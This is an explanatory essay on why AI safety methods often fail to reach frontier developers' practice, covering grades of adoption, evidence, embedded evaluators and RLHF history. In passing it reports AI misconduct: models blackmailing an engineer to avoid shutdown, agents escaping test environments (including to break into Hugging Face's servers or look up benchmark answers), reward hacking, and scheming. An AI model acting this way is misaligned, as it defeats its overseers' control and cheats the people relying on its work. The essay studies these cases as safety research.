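# Why AI safety research often fails to reach developer practice

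## What it means for a safety method to be adopted

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. University groups, government institutes, nonprofits and AI companies carry it out. They mostly produce methods, such as ways to clean the data a model learns from, train it to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release or monitor it in use. Usually only the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models can apply these methods to them. These companies, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They use some published safety methods every day but have never used many others.

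Researchers have begun to treat this gap as a problem in its own right. In May 2026, more than 100 people from universities, government safety institutes, civil society and frontier developers in 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In their joint statement of July 2026, they concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that the state of practice lags behind the state of the art. They argued that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers adopt good practice. In the body of the statement they were more cautious, writing that established methods would likely have prevented some incidents. These methods were prompting, further training, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring. This is an expert judgement, not a count of incidents.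 The contributors also wrote that more research is needed on what happens inside companies when safeguards are missing or too weak.

A developer adopts a method when it uses the method in training, testing or running its own models. Citing a paper or mentioning a method in a safety framework does not count as adoption. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. How close a method comes to adoption depends partly on which stage of model development would use it, because different people control each stage.

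### How a frontier model is made and run

Developers begin work on a model by collecting a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and removing duplicates and some harmful material. A natural safety method at this stage is to filter out text that would teach the model dangerous skills. Several recent works, including *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), treat such filtering as a key way to make models safer, even after someone has tampered with them.

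There is good evidence for filtering training data in at least one domain. Researchers who removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data found that the model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as models whose protections came from later training. The team that assembles the data would have to agree to the filtering, and it has reasons to hesitate. Filtering at this scale is expensive, filters make mistakes, especially across many languages, and a filter that drops virology papers also drops legitimate biology.

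In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from this data. The run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A safety method at this stage could consist of adding text that shows AI systems behaving well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* raises the possibility that interventions during pretraining could shape a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested a similar idea at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it further on fictional stories about admirable AIs and machine-written documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Adding such text to pretraining itself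 would require the consent of the people in charge of the run, who cannot cheaply repeat it if something goes wrong.

Post-training is the training after a model has learned to predict text, and it shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff first train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. Developers adopted learning from human feedback at this stage, and they could adopt a new safety signal here too if the staff who set the signals' relative weights accept it. The weights matter because one signal can reduce the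 effect of another. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with users).

The resulting model passed pre-release testing. OpenAI used sets of test questions, informal trials by experienced staff, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. Only some of these tests could block a launch, and those mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception or invented facts were used more to track progress. No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not "become part of the deployment process". Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the trial users liked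 it, and OpenAI launched it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. It then committed to adding sycophancy tests and letting behavioural problems block a launch.

A new safety test needs approval from whoever decides on launches, and an outside test must also compete with the developer's own. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), practitioners often build internal evaluation tools that they consider more relevant than public benchmarks and rarely share. For major launches, developers publish some results in a system card, which describes a released model's tests and safeguards.

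When deploying a model, a developer can add safeguards around it, which are measures that prevent or detect harmful behaviour or misuse. Many safeguards rely on a classifier, a model that labels a text or exchange, for example as harmful or harmless. The classifier can be a second language model instructed to judge each request, but a second model of similar ability can double the cost of every exchange. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper design, the activation probe. While a language model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

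The simplest version is a linear probe. Training finds one weight for each number in a token's list of activations. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and averages the sums over all tokens in the request. The score is (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is the list of weights, and n is the number of tokens. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a warning. The watched model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only this small calculation. A cascade combines the two kinds of classifier. The probe scores all traffic, and its result is final when the score is very low or very high. The language model classifies the remaining requests. The team that operates the product would have to agree to any of these designs, since it is responsible for computing costs, delays, and false positives, which are harmless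 requests that a safeguard flags or blocks.

Developers also use their models inside the company, often before the public can. By 2026 this included building new models and automating parts of safety testing. One safety method suited to internal use is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) can reach or change. Adopting one would require the company's own researchers and engineers to accept the restriction on their work.

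### Four grades of adoption

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes as common the approaches that aim to keep harmful knowledge or abilities out of models. "Common" could mean that each company has run a single experiment or that the approaches are a fixed step in every release. Distinguishing four grades of adoption is more informative than a general statement about use: tried on a frontier model, used once for a release, used routinely on some products, and used routinely on all products.

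Anthropic's work on blackmail includes examples of several grades of adoption. Kutasov and colleagues first tried their methods on experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Customers did not use these versions, so this is the lowest grade. Anthropic used one of the training sets, made up of scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test, for a single generation of production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This counts as use for a release but not as standing use.

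Google's activation probes, which monitor user-facing versions of Gemini for attempted cyberattacks, are in standing use on some products. The closest example of standing use everywhere is again from Anthropic, which has applied the broader techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

"Everywhere" refers to the models of one developer. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other organisations may depend on details the team did not document, or may find their models respond differently. The grade also measures how widely a method is used, not how well. For example, nearly all frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, but the rigour of the tests varies greatly.

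### Three reasons for non-use

A published method may go unused because it does not work, because it works but would not benefit the company adopting it, or because its inventors never meant it for current systems. Only the second case is plainly a failure to move research into practice.

Outsiders often think a company has neglected a method when in fact the method does not work. They see a published success and no sign that the company uses the method, but it may work only under the conditions of the original test. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios are an example. Kutasov and colleagues first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists the temptation to misbehave. This lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training on transcripts in which the assistant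 also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%.

The method succeeded by that measure. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on a different set of conversations, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text and did better on a broader audit. If the team had published only the scores on the three tests, a reader could have concluded that Anthropic had found a method that worked and then abandoned it.

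Other gaps in practice have a similar explanation. "Unlearning" algorithms aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but even versions designed to withstand tampering have resisted only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. In a large 2025 competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. Developers have made such attacks take more work, but no known method reliably stops them. The Singapore claim about preventable incidents cannot apply to these failures.

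Developers may not adopt a method that works because they bear the burden while other people receive most of the benefit. The method can require more computing, delay a launch, annoy users, or take staff time to rebuild and test if it was developed elsewhere. Sexual deepfakes are a fairly clear example. The Singapore contributors considered the science of preventing image-based abuse comparatively mature, and thought the main constraint was standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse to undress people in photographs, but some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards, and incidents increased greatly. The contributors also wrote that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some prominent incidents of the past year, but that market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them.

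The sycophancy episode at OpenAI is a less certain example. Commercial signals favoured the launch, since trial users liked the model. There was a research project on emotional reliance, but it is unclear whether a working test was ready to use.

It is not always clear whether a method does not work or works but is not worth its drawbacks, because a developer's measure of success may already include the burden on users. When Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their probes, they minimised a weighted combination of missed attacks and false positives, and gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary, unrelated requests. A researcher who counted only missed attacks could give a high rating to a detector that would fail by this standard.

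Finally, some research concerns systems that do not yet exist. Researchers working on scalable oversight, for instance, look for ways that people or weaker models could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One proposal is to have two strong systems debate each other so that a weaker judge can spot the errors. The absence of such a method from a current product is only weak evidence about its value. But it may become useful sooner than its inventors expected, because developers already use AI systems internally to oversee other AI systems.

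## How outsiders can tell which safety methods developers use

Outsiders need to know what a developer does internally to give a method one of the four grades of adoption, but developers keep much of this secret. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

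The information developers publish about training is often too general to identify a method. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI listed three sources of training data: public material on the internet, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of Stanford CRFM's assessments of how much developers disclose, gives this account of data acquisition a score of 0. Even when developers are known to use a method, the details can be unclear. For example, developers train models on people's rankings of responses, but people disagree about which response is better. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) looked for how commercial developers deal with conflicting rankings and found no satisfactory answers beyond a few reports on experiments.

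A paper on a safety method by a company's own researchers does not show that the company uses the method in its products. Researchers often test methods on experimental models that are never released to customers, as Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did at first.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The best public evidence of adoption is a developer's explicit statement, in a paper or system card, that a named product uses a named method. Kramár and colleagues made such a statement about Gemini's probes, and Kutasov and colleagues made one about Claude's training. A false statement would embarrass the company and, where disclosure laws apply, might be illegal. But it is still the company's own account, which may leave out how much traffic a safeguard covers and can become outdated if the developer drops the method without announcing it.

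In a shadow deployment, a developer runs a new classifier on real requests and records its decisions but does not let it block anything. Published results from such a test are good evidence that a method is practical, because they show how it performs on real traffic and how many false positives it produces. They are weaker evidence of adoption, and on their own support only the lowest grade, "tried on a frontier model", because the developer may still decide against the method.

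Product documentation can show that a safeguard is in ongoing use, but it rarely identifies the method used. For example, a company might write that its service screens requests for dangerous content without saying whether it does so with an activation probe, a second language model or a list of banned words.

Outside tests of a model's behaviour reveal even less about method. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the cause could be filtered training data, post-training or a classifier that blocks the answer. Such tests are common. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed developers about safety, that outside assessors had received early and launch-candidate versions of o3. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external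 testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss the procedures around it, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside developers, but the argument is correct for any safeguard that operates only within the company.

Current and former staff can describe undocumented practices. However, each person sees only part of a large company, and staff who talk about confidential work risk their jobs. Their accounts are most convincing when several people with different interests agree.

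A developer's failure to mention a method is the weakest evidence that it doesn't use the method, and it counts only if the developer had an occasion to mention it. If a system card lists a model's safeguards in detail but omits activation probes, the company probably did not use probes for that model. The same omission is very weak evidence when the card has only a general paragraph on safeguards.

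### Deliberative alignment, from paper to system card

Deliberative alignment, a training method from OpenAI, is unusually easy for outsiders to trace. It applies to models that write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It aims to make the model consider the relevant safety policy in that reasoning when a request may be harmful. As Spelda and Stritecky describe it, a reward model with access to the safety policies first selects good examples of reasoning and answers, and OpenAI trains the model on them. The reward model then scores new responses during reinforcement learning.

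Guan and colleagues published deliberative alignment in December 2024 and wrote that OpenAI had used it to align its o-series reasoning models. That is already an explicit statement of deployment. The o1 system card, from the same month, stated that the model reasons about OpenAI's safety policies through deliberative alignment, and the card for o3 and o4-mini repeated this in April 2025. A statement about one release would support only the grade "used once for a release", but these statements cover several releases, so they support standing use on some products.

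OpenAI's system cards do not show that it uses deliberative alignment routinely in all its models. They also do not show how much of the models' good behaviour is due to deliberative alignment rather than other training. While OpenAI offered models trained with this method, it also offered GPT-4o, which the published method did not fit because GPT-4o answers without first writing out its reasoning.

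A method's name can also mislead. OpenAI and Apollo Research later tested a version of deliberative alignment that trains models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against the wishes of the people in charge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this joint work as a stress test of OpenAI's training. The study shows that OpenAI tried the anti-scheming version on frontier models, which earns that version the lowest grade. Someone who searched system cards for "deliberative alignment" could wrongly give the anti-scheming version the original method's higher grade.

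### Safety research that stays inside companies

Some safety research never becomes public. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collected statements from current and former employees of three frontier developers. Its author was confident that these companies keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

Two accounts of how much safety work OpenAI publishes appear to conflict, but they could both be right. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, wrote that it publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions, and there may be much more of that work than of existential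 risk research. But Steven Adler, another former employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao conceded that his experience might not be typical.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that researchers at Google DeepMind faced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. By contrast, two researchers at Anthropic told the essay's author that staff are largely free to publish, but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

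Many of the possible reasons for not publishing safety work are benign. Good papers take a long time to write, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth one. Details of a successful attack on a released model could help people who want to misuse it. Some safety findings would also help others build more capable models. Researchers also worry that published descriptions of bad behaviour could end up in a model's training data and lead the model to pick up that behaviour.

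Companies may also withhold safety research out of self-interest. A company with better safety methods than its rivals can attract cautious customers and comply sooner with new regulation. If a method works but is too expensive, publishing it exposes the company to criticism for not using it. Papers that describe a problem without a solution are also bad publicity, and a former policy researcher at OpenAI said they had become much harder to publish there. According to the essay, the benign reasons probably account for most unpublished work.

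The best evidence for the competitive motive comes from another industry. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who work on autonomous vehicles and found that companies guard crash data partly because they regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. This makes it more plausible that AI developers behave similarly, but does not show that they do.

Unpublished work biases any count of unused research in both directions. Suppose someone takes 100 published methods, finds public signs that developers use 20, and concludes that they ignore the other 80. If developers use some of those 80 without announcing it, the count of unused methods is too high. But the count also omits methods that companies invented, tested and abandoned without publishing anything, which makes it too low. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, and the share of safety research that reaches practice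 is even less certain because methods that companies develop and use in secret are missing too.

Embargoes also delay publication, so a method may have been in use for half a year before outsiders read about it. Recent work can therefore look less used than it is.

### What published research covers

The published research is itself skewed. Ilan Strauss and three colleagues surveyed 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading AI companies and six US research universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. According to the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the researchers defined eight categories and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, assign papers to them. When institutions wrote a paper together, each received credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

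By this count, 96% of the companies' safety research dealt with pre-deployment matters such as alignment, benchmarking and interpretability. Only 4% dealt with persuasion, misinformation, medical or financial harm, copyright and other risks that may appear only when people use a product. In the summary's subtitle, the 4% refers to generative AI papers in general, but in the text it refers to corporate safety research.

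The survey shows that public research on deployed systems is rare, but the 4% doesn't measure how often companies adopt safety methods. A paper on alignment counts as pre-deployment work even if the company uses the method in every product, as with learning from human feedback. A company may also study its deployed products closely and publish nothing about it. Strauss and colleagues think that companies have commercial incentives to play down problems in their products, while outsiders cannot study deployed systems themselves because the companies hold the data, including users' prompts, the models' outputs and records of when a safeguard intervened.

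The team proposed giving outsiders tiered access to such records. Public researchers would see limited samples, verified auditors could run broad searches, and regulators could obtain more detail. Outsiders could answer many questions about adoption directly from records of safeguard interventions, which would show that a safeguard was running and how often it intervened.

### Evaluators inside the companies

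In 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators can see some of what system cards leave out, but the companies control part of what the evaluators publish.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment under the new arrangement, but it accepted free use of the company's models.

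That assessment concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

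Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

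METR was also able to publish a judgement that was partly unfavourable to Anthropic. Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Neither the report nor the review is a full list of the safety methods Anthropic uses. Someone with METR's access could compile one, but Anthropic could redact it.

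OpenAI followed in November 2026, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire. All four can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. It had prepared for this in September by publishing principles for outside assessors. These included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

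Two of the agreements directly concern adoption. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own safety controls or those of their successors. They will look at training, testing and internal use, and at whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

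The other agreement covers the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot beginning in December. The pilot's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a selection of these tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the raw chains of thought from a handful of models. They can ask for more access and will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined.

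Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because outsiders have no other way to study those models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

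Critics have compared these terms with the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

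### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 raised doubts about how safe it is to do so. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a report in late August. In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any request from METR or Redwood, a second outside group.

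On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. It also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

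The three researchers gave different accounts of why they had lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the joint letter, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

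Public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers are the only source for what the company told them. In their letter of 8 October, the three wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access.

OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four partners it announced in November. The fear of narrower access is harder to judge. Apollo's agreement requires its assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. NPR also reported OpenAI's response that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. No public evidence shows whether the dismissals influenced this rule.

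## Methods that also improve the product

Companies may adopt an alignment technique (a way of making a model act as people intend) mainly when it improves the product, which could explain why developers use some safety methods and ignore others. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, AE Studio argues that the leading developers use learning from human feedback because competition requires it, and not necessarily because they care deeply about alignment. AE Studio does alignment research and wants more public funding for the field, so it has an interest in presenting such research as good business.

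The hypothesis would be weaker if developers often adopted methods that make their products worse, or if they tolerated a problem that hurts paying customers despite knowing how to reduce it.

### How human feedback made GPT-3 useful

Researchers first used human feedback in 2017, to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later used it to train language models to summarise text. OpenAI then applied it to the full range of requests customers were sending to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. In one example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 was asked what a list in a piece of code was for and produced four multiple-choice options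 but no answer.

The team hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps. In the first step, the contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors themselves. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these responses.

In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons between pairs. A separate model, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give each response a score. For one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

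loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the response the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other response, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer y₁. If both responses have the same score, this probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training corrects the reward model more strongly.

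The third step was reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with scores from the reward model and no further human labels. But a reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model that pursues its score too hard can end up with responses that score well and that people dislike. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

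r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives response y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely, its penalty is about 2.3β.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Training the largest version this way took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

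However, the method made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this kind of loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by also training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. This adds a term to the formula, γ log π(x′), which rewards the model for assigning a high probability to original text x′. With this addition, the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on the reading tests and translation, and the contractors liked its responses about as much as before. Increasing the drift penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

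The safety benefits were smaller than the gain in usefulness. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% less toxic output when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt didn't, and the model was no less biased. During training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm. The models usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, which the team considered perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

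This history fits the commercial hypothesis well. Learning from human feedback cost little, customers clearly preferred the results, and the side effects could be fixed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". However, the case also fits other explanations, since InstructGPT's developers already worked at the company that adopted the method.

### Feedback from AI systems and automatic checks

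Human comparisons of a model's answers take time to collect and can teach it the wrong lesson. Anthropic's contractors had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the company's early assistant learned to avoid controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that refuses harmful requests but explains why. They replaced human judgements of harm with those of an AI system that followed about ten written principles.

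Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, a model that has been trained only to be helpful responds to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. If a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it may recommend a tool. The researchers then instruct the model to criticise its response according to one of the principles and rewrite it. They can repeat this several times, choosing a principle at random each time. They then train a fresh copy of the pretrained model to imitate the final versions.

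The second stage resembles the second and third steps of InstructGPT's training. The model writes two responses to a harmful prompt, and an AI system chooses the one that better fits a principle. People still compared responses for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on both the AI system's choices and the human comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning.

In tests with 52-billion-parameter models, contractors rated the new models as less harmful than the older ones at the same level of helpfulness. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. This probably lowered the scores of the older models, which had learned to be evasive. The instruction was reasonable, since an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless, but it means the result partly reflects a change in what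 counted as a good response.

Anthropic later used Constitutional AI for Claude, and the commercial hypothesis can explain this too. The method gave users fewer unhelpful refusals, and the company did not have to collect new harm labels whenever it changed its aims. But the method also made the model less harmful, so this case doesn't show whether Anthropic adopted it for commercial reasons, for safety, or both.

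Developers have since added sources of reward besides human preference, such as the written safety policies in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The Chinese developer Moonshot says in its launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, that it trained the model with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. In this kind of training, an automatic check can often supply the reward, for example by testing whether a program runs correctly.

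AE Studio lists ten more papers as evidence that safety techniques can improve performance. In one, Lin and colleagues (2023) reduced the alignment tax by averaging a model's parameters from before and after training on human feedback. In another, a model learned mathematics better when each step of its reasoning was marked correct or incorrect. The essay does not show that any leading developer adopted these methods, so they are evidence only of commercial potential. Some are also hard to distinguish from ordinary capability research. In one of these, a model generates and recombines candidate solutions to planning problems. AE Studio also proposes grants, computing credits and preferential contracts for companies that adopt alignment methods, which suggests that better performance is not enough to ensure adoption.

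### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an apparent counterexample to the hypothesis, because Moonshot deliberately made the model worse at hacking. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the model's parameters, or weights, and did not want to extend what freely available models could do. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove many of its safeguards.

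In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. Finding and exploiting flaws helps security teams test their own systems, so some legitimate customers got a weaker product. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account unusually frank for a product launch.

The sacrifice was limited, though. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so customers still got a model that was much better at hacking. K3.1 Pro also kept the coding ability that most of Moonshot's customers pay for. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

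The protection was limited for similar reasons. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts presumably affected only the additional training data, not K3's original training data. Much of the remaining hacking ability probably comes from general coding skill. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

Moonshot also had reasons to act besides improving the product. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British and American government institutes that test AI models had found that K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*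 (2026) linked the curbs to growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks.

The decision is good evidence against a narrow version of the hypothesis, in which only product quality matters, but weak evidence against a broader version that includes a company's reputation and its relations with governments. The decision also covers only one release, so the method's grade is "used once for a release".

### Cheating by agents

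If commercial value reliably led to adoption, developers would quickly fix faults that hurt their customers. One such fault is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing the task properly. A customer who delegates work to an agent may pay for a result that only looks finished.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* provides some direct evidence of harm to users. It presents 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted by type and severity. The model rated 17.1% of them as causing significant but recoverable harm and another 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and only 6% concern reward hacking in particular. They show that misbehaviour sometimes harms users significantly, but not how often, because nobody knows how many uses of agents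 went well.

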